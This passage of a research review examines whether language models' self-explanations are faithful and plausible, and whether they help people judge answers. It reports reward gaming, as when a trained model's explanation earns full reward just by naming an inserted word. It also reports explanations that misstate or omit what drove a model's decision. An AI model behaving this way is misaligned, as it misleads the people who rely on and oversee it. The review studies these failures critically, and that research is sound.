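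The positive evidence therefore supports using a model's explanations to predict how it will treat ordinary cases similar to those it has explained. For example, if an employer reads that GPT-5.2 gives great weight to a short time at the company, they can expect its prediction to change for longer-serving staff, and can test whether it does. The evidence is strongest for questions about short descriptions of people that have two possible answers, because most of the experiments used such questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that an average may not give enough assurance where a single failure could be serious.

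The negative evidence shows that a factor can influence a model's output without appearing in its explanation. A bank that wants to know whether religion affects its model's loan decisions therefore has to vary the applicants' religion and compare the results, because the explanations may not mention it. But tests for omissions do not justify ignoring what explanations do mention. They are designed to find particular failures, so they cannot show how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

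Someone disputing a decision can use the check from Madsen and colleagues to get some evidence about it if they have access to the model. The job applicant could change the degree on the résumé, as the explanation suggests, and submit it again. If the model still rejects the résumé, the explanation was wrong about what would change the decision. If the model accepts it, changing the degree was enough, but a different name on the original résumé might have worked too.

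## Whether faithfulness and plausibility must conflict

The claim that faithfulness and plausibility conflict can mean three things. The weakest version is that they are distinct, so an explanation can have one without the other. A stronger version is that they trade off in existing systems, so improving one usually worsens the other. The strongest is that they must trade off in every system anyone could build.

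Lyu and colleagues' two extreme cases show that faithfulness and plausibility are distinct, but distinct properties don't have to trade off. Height and weight, for example, are distinct, yet taller people tend to weigh more.

The strongest version of the claim, that faithfulness and plausibility always conflict, is false. If a model labels the swing pair neutral because a child need not be a daughter, an explanation that gives this reason is both faithful and plausible. More generally, a faithful explanation will be plausible whenever the model reasons as people do.

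A conflict can still be unavoidable for a particular model. No faithful explanation of the constructed model's shortcut can resemble the crowd worker's explanation. Rewording would not resolve this, so the developer would have to change how the model decides. But the conflict affects only one sense of plausibility. A developer who read that the model counts words would reject this as a reason for the label, but could find it entirely convincing as a description of the model.

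Agarwal and colleagues call for methods that make self-explanations more faithful without making them less plausible, which would make little sense if the two had to conflict. Existing systems may still trade one for the other, but much of the usual evidence doesn't test this. Pipelines that lose accuracy to gain faithfulness, for instance, don't necessarily lose plausibility. To observe a trade-off, researchers have to measure both properties on the same explanations.

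### Measuring both on the same explanations

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, asked language models to classify texts and list the words behind each answer. To measure plausibility, they compared these words with the ones human annotators had marked, using kappa, a score that discounts agreement by chance:

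kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and a person agree on 85% of the words and chance alone would give 70%, kappa is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. To measure faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words and recorded how the model's predictions changed. They ran the same tests on a post-hoc method that traces a prediction back through the network. The self-explanations agreed with people more closely than the post-hoc method did and were about as faithful, so they were more plausible with no visible loss of faithfulness.

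However, they included only texts that the models had classified correctly. Annotators mark the words that support the correct label, so a model is most likely to have relied on the same words when its own label is correct. A model that classifies a scathing review as positive has probably relied on something else.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They tested two sizes of Gemma and one of Llama 3 on excerpts from film reviews and on the titles of food recall notices, which the models sorted by type of hazard. In one excerpt, a reviewer writes that a film hints it could be a blast, but "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 classified the excerpt as negative and gave that sentence as the most important phrase.

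They compared the listed phrases with human annotations and with scores calculated from the models' gradients and attention weights. The phrases could match human judgment well but did not fully follow the models' decision process. The models' F1 scores were only 0.30 to 0.36 on the recall notices, compared with about 0.9 on the film reviews, yet their phrases for the notices correlated clearly with those food safety experts marked. A model may therefore choose the same words as an expert and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

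The team's *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to a third task and to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and found the same gap. It suggests that a model's list of important words is a "guess" based on its training data.

These results are compatible. Standard post-hoc methods aren't fully faithful, so an explanation can be as faithful as one of them without being fully faithful itself. Randl and colleagues found explanations that were more plausible than faithful, but this doesn't show a trade-off, in which making the explanations more faithful would have made them less plausible.

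### Edits that change the model's own answer

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) measured the faithfulness and plausibility of explanations in which a model edits an input to change its own answer, as when Llama 2 changed the degree on a résumé. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on a version of e-SNLI in which the model decides only whether one sentence entails the other.

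An edit counts as faithful if the model changes its answer when given the edited text. To measure agreement with people, Kalyvas and colleagues calculated what share of a model's changes fell on words that annotators had marked as evidence. Suppose an annotator marks only "terrible" in "The acting was terrible" and the model rewrites the sentence as "The directing was excellent". One of the two changes falls on the marked word, so the edit scores 0.5.

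The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family. The figures are percentages, averaged over three ways of prompting.

| Task and model family | Edits that changed the answer: smallest model | Largest model | Changes on human-marked words: smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 4.2 | 89.3 | 33.4 | 50.0 |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12.4 | 87.3 | 29.8 | 58.5 |
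| e-SNLI, Llama | 19.8 | 88.5 | 25.7 | 50.5 |
| e-SNLI, Qwen | 51.4 | 93.6 | 34.1 | 49.8 |

With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the answer rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points, and the share of changes made to human-marked words rose by 3.2 points. The first trend can't continue for long, since the largest models are already close to 90%, and it had slowed within the study. With the basic prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded on 79.9% of film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model on 82.4%, despite being about three doublings larger.

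Some of the improvement may also reflect general competence. A small model can fail because it edits text badly or gives nearly every review the same label, while a large one can succeed through general language ability, even if it has no information about its own behavior.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations are also more human-aligned. Their data show this when comparing models, but not when comparing individual explanations. Suppose that 30% of a hypothetical small model's edits match the human evidence, and that these edits succeed 20% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. In a hypothetical large model, 50% of edits match, and the success rates are 80% for matching edits and 100% for the others. Overall success rises from 34% to 90% and matching rises from 30% to 50%, but within each model the edits that match the human evidence are less faithful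 than the others. The published averages can't rule out such a pattern.

Changing the prompt gives better evidence about trade-offs because the model stays the same. In one version of the task, the model first had to list the words behind its answer and then edit only those. This raised the share of changes on human-marked words in most cases. For the three largest Qwen models, that share rose on both tasks and fewer edits changed the answer, so their explanations became more plausible but somewhat less faithful. With the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of changes on human-marked words rose from 42.5% to 60.2%, while the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 92.0% to 82.4%.

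The largest Llama model did not show a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. On film reviews, the same prompt raised the share of its changes that fell on human-marked words from 43.9% to 58.4%, and its rate of successful edits from 82.4% to 89.4%. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this prompt lowers faithfulness, but it produced more successful edits than the basic prompt in 11 of their 20 combinations of model and task. The trade-off therefore appears in some models but not in others.

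### Finding the boundary

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found the same kind of explanation unreliable. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on short descriptions of people and houses. In one task, the model was given a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and decided whether the house cost more than $1.5 million. The researchers asked the model about all 1,600 combinations of these features, so they knew exactly where its answer changed.

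They could then check whether an edit changed the answer and also how much larger it was than necessary. They measured the size of an edit by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results:

distance = average of (change in feature / range of feature)

Suppose a house has 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 4,000 square feet. Bedrooms range from 1 to 5, so adding one is a quarter of the range, which gives a distance of about 0.06 when averaged over the four features. If that would have changed the answer, but the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet, the distance is 0.62 and the edit overshoots by about 0.55.

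When Mayne and colleagues asked only for an edit that would change the answer, o3 succeeded every time. But its edits overshot by an average of 0.42 on house prices, and when it had to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest one 46% of the time. That explanation was true and believable but uninformative, since buyers already know that very large houses cost more.

When asked for the smallest edit that would change their prediction, the models usually changed too little. Averaged over the seven models, the success rate on a task about people's incomes fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. On house prices, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate fell from 100% to 15.2%. These explanations are worse than the mansion example, because a clinician who asked what would lower a patient's predicted risk could get a specific, believable but false answer.

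Mayne and colleagues found evidence against two possible explanations for the models' failures. Unstable answers seemed an unlikely cause, because 91.4% of Llama's failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Misunderstanding of the distance measure also seemed unlikely, because o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. The researchers suspect that the models don't try to predict their own behavior. They found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 samples of reasoning text from a DeepSeek model. Instructing that model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

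The two studies seem to disagree sharply. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed its own answer on 82% to 96% of film reviews in one study and on 15% of houses in the other. The versions differ slightly (3.1 and 3.3), but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success.

The prompts explain part of it, since removing the request for the smallest edit raised Llama 3.3 from 15% to 100% on the same houses. But Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits.

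The most likely remaining cause is that "minimal" means something different in each task. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived and do not claim their models found the smallest edit that would work. In their sample prompt, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit keeps the sentence's form but reverses every opinion in it, so it resembles the mansion more than the extra bedroom. A comparable test on reviews would measure how mild the criticism must become before the model stops classifying the review as negative. Neither team ran the same model on both kinds of task, so this explanation remains untested.

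If this is right, large models can identify which changes push an answer in a given direction, but not how large those changes must be. Shared human knowledge of language or houses is enough to identify the direction, so a plausible edit will usually push the answer the intended way. Plausibility doesn't help with the size of the edit, which depends on the model's own threshold, because adding one bathroom sounds as reasonable as adding two.

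Checking a model's explanations with software can make up for some of this. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl and colleagues also found that edits often failed to change the answer, so they had the model generate many varied candidates and kept those that passed a check. If 15% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, 19 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The explanations they kept were plausible and did change the answer, and producing them was on average 16 times faster than using SHAP, a common post-hoc method. However, the check makes the explanations reliable without making the model any better at predicting which edits will change its answer.

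### Training for both

A developer who wants both properties can also train for them. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) did this for highlights with a system called UNIREX, in which a classifier and a highlighter learn together from a combined objective:

loss = classification error + α × unfaithfulness + β × mismatch with human highlights

The unfaithfulness term uses the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, and the weights α and β set how much each goal matters. Because the classifier is also being trained, it can learn to rely on the words that people mark. This resolves the conflict by changing the classifier itself, as a developer would have to do with the constructed model.

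Chan and colleagues reported that highlighters trained this way also worked on unfamiliar datasets and tasks. But they trained the system on the same scores they used to evaluate it. The system could learn to lose confidence whenever the highlighted words are removed, which would improve its scores without showing how the classifier uses those words when the text is intact.

More recent methods train language models to explain themselves without using human explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* takes its training examples from the model's own behavior. The researchers deleted each word of a text in turn to find the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's answer. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They then trained the model to name the word, blank it out, or replace it with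 one that should change the answer, such as "love". They used 50,000 examples for each of two sizes of Tulu 2, a model built on Llama 2.

An explanation passes the test if following it changes the model's answer. Training improved the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and kind of explanation. For the larger model on short social media posts, the rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for explanations that named a word and from 30.3% to 59.5% for those that replaced one. Rates are low partly because of the test itself, since many answers stay the same whichever single word is removed. Even the researchers' training examples passed only about 30% of the time when they named or blanked out a word.

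Training the model to name words in the posts raised its pass rate for naming words by 7.2 percentage points on natural language inference and 4.4 points on news topics. It also made the model better at blanking out and replacing words in the posts, which it had not been trained to do. Training on blanking out and replacing words transferred poorly to new tasks.

The model may have learned only to do well on the test, because the researchers used word deletion both to choose its training examples and to grade it. They argue that it did not just memorize a vocabulary, since it successfully named words like "hate" and "sad" in the posts but "Iraq" and "Google" in the news. This is reasonable evidence against a fixed list, though a model could still learn to find words whose deletion matters without learning to describe how it combines them.

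The pass rate could also rise because the model's answers became easier to change. The researchers say classification accuracy held up well enough, but when they trained the larger model to name words, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on natural language inference and from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics.

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on whether the explanation mentions something that changed the answer. They insert a word or a hint into a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. The model then explains its answer to the altered question:

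reward = 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise

For example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says Jordan did this to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is inserted, the model says Jordan wanted to take the credit. The explanation earns the reward only if it mentions "secretly". If the word had made no difference, the explanation would earn the reward by leaving it out. For each question, the model writes 16 explanations, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

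The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would therefore receive half the rewards. Its faithfulness score, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it, would be zero. A model that mentioned 40 of 50 insertions that changed the answer and 10 of 50 that didn't would score 0.6.

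Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B were trained separately on random words and on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The table gives their scores on new questions from the two training datasets and on two datasets not used in training.

| Insertion and model | Familiar datasets: before training | After | New datasets: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
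| Random words, Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Hints, Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Hints, Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The gains were large on familiar datasets, but only training on hints transferred well to new ones. Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to others. Cheah and colleagues highlight a score of 0.178, which they describe in the text as that of a Llama model trained on random words and tested on hints. In their results table, however, that score belongs to the model trained on hints and tested on random words. The model trained on random words and tested on hints scored only 0.057.

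A shortcut could explain this pattern. The hints always point to a wrong answer, and the model has access to its own answer when it writes the explanation. It could therefore learn to mention the teacher whenever its answer agrees with the teacher's. This rule would usually be right and would work on any dataset, but it would require no information about how the model reached its answer. A random word offers no such clue. Cheah and colleagues did not test for this shortcut.

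They did check for two others. The trained models did not copy more of the question into their explanations, but they wrote shorter ones, especially when they omitted the insertion. The researchers also warn that they labeled insertions as influential or not by testing the original model. Training may have changed its answers, so some of the gain may come from answers that now fit those labels better.

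One of their examples shows how little the reward can require. Remy is in a hurry and cuts to the chase while giving directions, and the question is what Remy will want to do next. Llama switched to the answer about making sure the directions were accurate after the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into a different option. Its explanation after training was that Remy would want to be concise, without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or organized in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't mention the word's effect on it, but it earned the full reward because it contains the word.

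A human reader would probably have rejected that explanation. Neither of these language model studies measured plausibility, so they can't show whether their training makes explanations both faithful and plausible. The training might even reveal a conflict between the two. If a model relies on a stray adverb or a teacher's opinion, training it to include this in its explanations makes them more faithful but harder to accept. To make them plausible as well, the developer would have to train the model to stop relying on such cues.

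## Whether explanations help people even when their faithfulness is uncertain

People who read a model's explanation often care less about how the model works than about whether its answer is right. For them, as for the student learning about factorials, the explanation can serve as an argument that they can check against the input and what they already know. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that answers "none" when asked which linguist invented the lightbulb. By itself, that answer looks like a failure. If the model adds that Thomas Edison invented the lightbulb and was not a linguist, the reader can look up both facts and see what was wrong with the question.

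### Explanations rated as arguments

Marasović and colleagues trained joint models to label and explain from only 48 examples per task. The four tasks were e-SNLI, ECQA, picking the more nonsensical of two sentences, and deciding whether a social media post is offensive. They call the explanations of such models "arguably more faithful and stable" than post-hoc ones because those explanations are intrinsic to the model. They cite earlier work for this claim but do not test it, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to verify claims of this kind.

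They measured plausibility. On most tasks, raters first had to choose the correct answer themselves. They then said whether the explanation justified it, on a scale from "no" (0) to "yes" (100). Averaged over the four tasks, human explanations scored 76.3, GPT-3's scored 50.6, and those of the largest model the team trained, with about 3 billion parameters, scored 43.4.

An explanation could score highly without giving a reason for the label. Nearly all explanations for inoffensive posts read "This post does not imply anything offensive", which only restates the label, yet the 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.6 on them. It scored 33.8 on offensive posts, where the explanation had to name the insult.

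On the task about nonsensical sentences, GPT-3 was less accurate than the 3-billion-parameter model (74% against 89%), but its explanations scored higher for plausibility (42.2 against 33.4). The raters saw only explanations of correct answers, so the scores don't show whether a bad explanation would have alerted anyone to a wrong answer.

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 each question together with the correct answer and asked only for an explanation. Because GPT-3 had not chosen the answer, its explanation could not describe how it made the choice. The team supplied the answers because people found it hard to rate an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer.

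Raters then compared GPT-3's explanations with crowd workers' explanations for 250 questions from each dataset. The prompts included sample explanations that the researchers had carefully written.

| Dataset | Preferred GPT-3 (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred the crowd worker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 78.9 | 13.9 | 7.2 |
| ECQA | 45.7 | 9.7 | 44.5 |
| e-SNLI | 40.7 | 9.7 | 49.6 |

Matching ECQA is more impressive than beating CoS-E, which is easy because its explanations are so noisy. Still, all three raters accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations on CommonsenseQA and 31.5% on SNLI. When GPT-3 wrote five explanations per question, at least one satisfied all three raters for 79.5% of questions on CommonsenseQA and 51.2% on SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore trained a filter on people's ratings to pick the best of the five.

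On CommonsenseQA, 59.9% of the explanations chosen by the filter were acceptable to all three raters, compared with 30.6% of those chosen at random. A filter given only the explanation, without the question or the answer, still reached 47.3%. Much of what makes an explanation acceptable can therefore be detected without knowing what it explains. Acceptability also correlated more with grammar (0.31) than with whether the explanation added new information (0.05), although readers need new information from an argument.

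Wiegreffe and colleagues do not claim that these explanations are faithful. They warn that the explanations could lead people to trust a system without good reason, and they advise against using them in real-world products. One of their checks illustrates the risk. GPT-3 got 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions right when it had to answer them itself, but raters found its explanations of the correct answers equally acceptable whether or not it would have chosen those answers, so a good explanation of an answer does not indicate that the model would have given it.

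The team concludes that GPT-3's explanations are not faithful enough for real-world use. Strictly speaking, GPT-3 made no decision that these explanations could be faithful to, so the result shows only that it could argue for an answer it would not have picked. Every answer in the study was correct, so the study did not test whether GPT-3 could argue as well for wrong ones.

### Three proposed uses

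Herrewijnen and colleagues generalize the argument view. They propose that researchers judge self-explanations by their actionability, which is how far the explanations help people make better decisions or take suitable action. They also propose three uses.

One use of language models is to make technical explanations accessible. A post-hoc tool might score the inputs to a risk model, and a language model would put the scores into words for a judge. The judge then depends on the accuracy of both the scores and the wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model can leave out part of a technical explanation or invent causes, and they recommend a verification step. The wording is fairly easy to verify. If the defendant's neighborhood has the highest score but the text cites two earlier convictions instead, software can detect the mismatch. Checking the wording doesn't show whether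 the scores themselves are faithful, which is the harder question and depends on the post-hoc tool.

Another use is to support a person's decision. A medical system could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. The remaining use is to present opposing views, perhaps from different language models, so that a group considers more possibilities before it decides.

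### Whether the proposal is consistent

Herrewijnen and colleagues describe self-explanations as potentially "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". This is in tension with their statements that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation and that actionability is no substitute for faithfulness.

An explanation of uncertain faithfulness may still be faithful, but readers who can't tell which explanations are faithful also don't know which ones are safe to act on.

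A more promising approach is to ask what the reader relies on. Suppose the medical system suggests an allergy because the patient's rash appeared a day after a new drug. The doctor can check the dates in the patient's record to judge whether the timing fits. The doctor then relies on the dates and on medical knowledge, so the system's internal process doesn't matter. On this reading, the warning about unfaithful explanations applies only to people who treat an explanation as a report on the model, so it is consistent with the proposals for supporting decisions and presenting opposing views.

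Herrewijnen and colleagues write that when language models make decisions themselves, self-explanations can help developers, regulators and the people affected to audit, debug and contest those decisions. This usually requires knowing what the decision was based on, which a self-explanation shows only if it is faithful. They call for safeguards such as constrained prompts and verification, and accept that self-explanations are not enough for fully autonomous systems in high-stakes settings. But a constrained prompt controls the form of an explanation without ensuring that it is true. Verification would require a test of faithfulness, and they argue that the existing tests do not suit language models.

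The table sorts the uses by what a person has to rely on.

| Use | What the user relies on | Does the explanation have to be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | What caused the wrong answer | Yes |
| Showing that a decision rested on bad grounds | What the decision was based on | Yes |
| Finding bias | Every factor that influenced the decision | Yes, and it must not omit any |
| Learning what would reverse a decision | How the model responds to one change | Only about that change, which the user may be able to test |
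| Reading a technical explanation in plain words | The technical explanation and its rewording | Yes, at both stages |
| Judging whether an answer is right | Facts and reasoning the user can check | No |
| Weighing opposing views | Facts and reasoning the user can check | No |

People can sometimes use an explanation to dispute a decision even if the explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan and its explanation cites an incorrect income figure. If a human reviewer then decides the case from scratch, the applicant can win by proving their real income, whatever the model relied on. But if the bank just corrects the figure and reruns the model, the applicant will win only if income affected the original decision.

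### Actionability as a standard for research

The idea of actionability comes from *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to research on neural networks in general. Research is actionable in this sense if it produces insights about a model that guide people's actions toward some goal outside interpretability research. The actions must be ones people would not otherwise have taken.

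This definition is narrower than the one Herrewijnen and colleagues take from it, because it requires an insight about the model. The dates of a rash and a prescription are facts about the patient, so a system that pointed them out could be very useful to the doctor without counting as actionable interpretability. Orgad and colleagues therefore give no support to the view that a useful explanation of a model need not be accurate. Their own medical example is a radiologist who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which the radiologist could learn only from a faithful explanation.

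What they require of an explanation depends on the action. When a developer wants to change a model, the explanation must correctly identify the parts that cause the behavior, and the developer should confirm this by altering those parts. For people who use a model's output, they propose three tests:

- whether explanations improve people's decisions, speed or reliance on the model
- whether people understand the explanations
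- whether the explanations stay stable when someone repeats the request or changes it slightly

Orgad and colleagues grade actionability by how concretely researchers specify an action and how well they have tested it. The proposal for self-explanations includes actions but has not been tested yet. Herrewijnen and colleagues ran no experiments, but they suggest comparing accuracy, time, workload and harmful overrides with and without explanations.

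The choice of comparison matters in such experiments. Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, and want researchers to include simpler alternatives. When an explanation serves as an argument, researchers could compare it with the answer alone or with the same amount of time spent using a search engine.

### How arguments change people's judgments

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist bad arguments on questions they can already answer. The study used 100 commonsense questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQa, a dataset about social situations. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the correct answer, and did the same for one wrong answer.

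One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". The argument for it was that a bedroom is private, and the argument against it was that many people share a bedroom, so it might not be.

People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, giving 3,000 ratings. An earlier study had collected ratings of the same answers without arguments. The table shows the average ratings. The "no argument" figures are calculated from the published changes.

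| Answers | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQa, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments for wrong answers made them seem more plausible, and arguments against correct answers lowered their ratings by more than a point. On Social IQa, wrong answers with a supporting argument scored slightly higher on average (2.81) than correct answers with an opposing one (2.72). No rater compared two answers under those conditions, but the averages suggest that one-sided arguments could reverse a judgment that people would get right by themselves.

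Arguments for correct answers also lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers infer that it is only plausible. If so, an explanation that defends a correct answer can weaken a reader's confidence in it.

After reading opposing arguments, as has been proposed, people still preferred the correct answers on average, but less clearly than they had with no help. The gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 points to 0.97 on Social IQa and from 1.94 to 1.46 on CommonsenseQA. Giving each side one argument of similar length may make a weak case look as strong as a good one. The result could differ for difficult questions, where readers begin with no idea of the answer and have more to learn from either side.

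The study has some limitations. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so part of the change could reflect different raters or instructions. The team chose GPT-4o because people in a preliminary test voted for its arguments most often, so other models' arguments might have less influence. A lower rating is also not always a mistake, because people do share bedrooms, and a reader who had not thought of this might reasonably become less certain.

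Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people find self-explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction is wrong. But GPT-4o argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, so its arguments did not explain its own predictions. The study is better evidence about the argument view, because it shows that readers can be poor judges of arguments even on familiar subjects. Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that developers optimize language models to give coherent and helpful responses, citing Palod and colleagues (2026), who study false trust in these models' explanations. Readers may mistake those qualities for insight into how the model works.

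### Convincing explanations as a sign of a right answer

An explanation of uncertain faithfulness could still help people if wrong answers usually came with worse explanations. In 2022, Ye and Durrett found some evidence of this with GPT-3 and similar models. The explanations were often unreliable and sometimes did not support the model's own answer. But when people judged an explanation to be consistent with the input and the answer, the answer was more likely to be right. *ZARA* (2023) reports a similar result on the four tasks that Marasović and colleagues used. Annotators saw each question and rated how plausibly the model's explanation justified its answer. Higher ratings were a strong signal that the answer was correct.

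However, this signal may reflect what the annotators already knew, with the explanations adding nothing. The annotators could see the questions and could answer many of them themselves. An annotator who knew that an answer was wrong would probably say that nothing justified it. Wiegreffe and colleagues had difficulty getting fair ratings of explanations for disputed answers, which suggests that this happens. The signal would be most useful on questions that readers can't answer, but that is where there is the least evidence for it.

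In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people do tasks with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

A later review, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks and found a broadly similar pattern. In comparisons involving 4,589 participants, people who received a system's predictions along with explanations did better than people who worked alone. In comparisons involving 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who received the predictions without explanations.

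To tell whether explanations help, researchers need to compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone, 80% with a prediction, and 81% with a prediction and an explanation. Comparing only the first and last figures would show a gain of 11 points, but the explanation would account for just one of them.

Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but the analysis covered explanations that scored the input features, showed similar examples or described what change would alter the prediction, and did not cover free-text self-explanations. These might help more, because they can state a reason the reader hadn't considered, or less, because they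 can make a wrong answer sound reasonable, and an average can hide both effects.

### When an explanation is easier to check than the answer

An argument saves a reader work only if checking it takes less effort than finding the answer. This is clearest in mathematics. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some time, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

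Explanations can also save readers time with long documents. If a tenant asks a model whether a 60-page contract lets them leave after six months, and the answer is yes with the clause quoted, the tenant can find the clause in a minute. If the answer is that the contract has no such clause, no quotation can prove it, and the tenant would have to read all 60 pages. Even a genuine quotation can mislead if another clause overrides it, because checking everything an explanation includes may not reveal what it leaves out.

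Explanations save readers little time on the common-sense questions, because a reader can decide whether a bedroom is private as fast as they can read an argument about it. They also save little time on the swing pair, since someone who reads "Child does not imply daughter" still has to compare the two sentences, although the explanation may help them notice a difference they had overlooked. When a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, the judge can confirm that the two convictions are real but not that they justify the prediction.

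Quick checks are also useless if wrong answers pass them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Working out an answer takes a reader ten minutes, and checking an explanation takes two. The reader checks all 100 explanations and, whenever one looks bad, works out the correct answer. In both cases in the table, the reader wrongly rejects the explanations of 8 right answers.

| | Poor explanations for wrong answers | Convincing explanations for wrong answers |
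|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the reader catches | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Total time | 430 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Right answers at the end | 95 | 84 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 72 of 77 (94%) | 72 of 88 (82%) |

Working everything out would take 1,000 minutes, so explanations are well worth the reader's time in the first case. In the second, the reader spends more than five hours to gain four right answers, and an answer with a convincing explanation is barely more likely to be right than any other.

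Developers can make explanations less useful by making them more convincing. If training improves the arguments for right and wrong answers alike, readers become less able to tell from an argument whether the answer is right. Training that rewards explanations people like, such as RLHF, could have this effect.

Using another language model to check the arguments may not solve this. Palta and colleagues also gave their questions to 17 language models. Arguments against correct answers lowered the average ratings given by OpenAI's models by 1.70 points on Social IQa and 1.74 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 1.39 and 1.08 for people. GPT-4o had written the arguments, and models may favor text from their own family, but models from other developers also lowered their ratings by more than a point. A program that runs a calculation or looks up a quotation isn't affected by an argument's style, but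 it can check only the parts that have a definite right answer.
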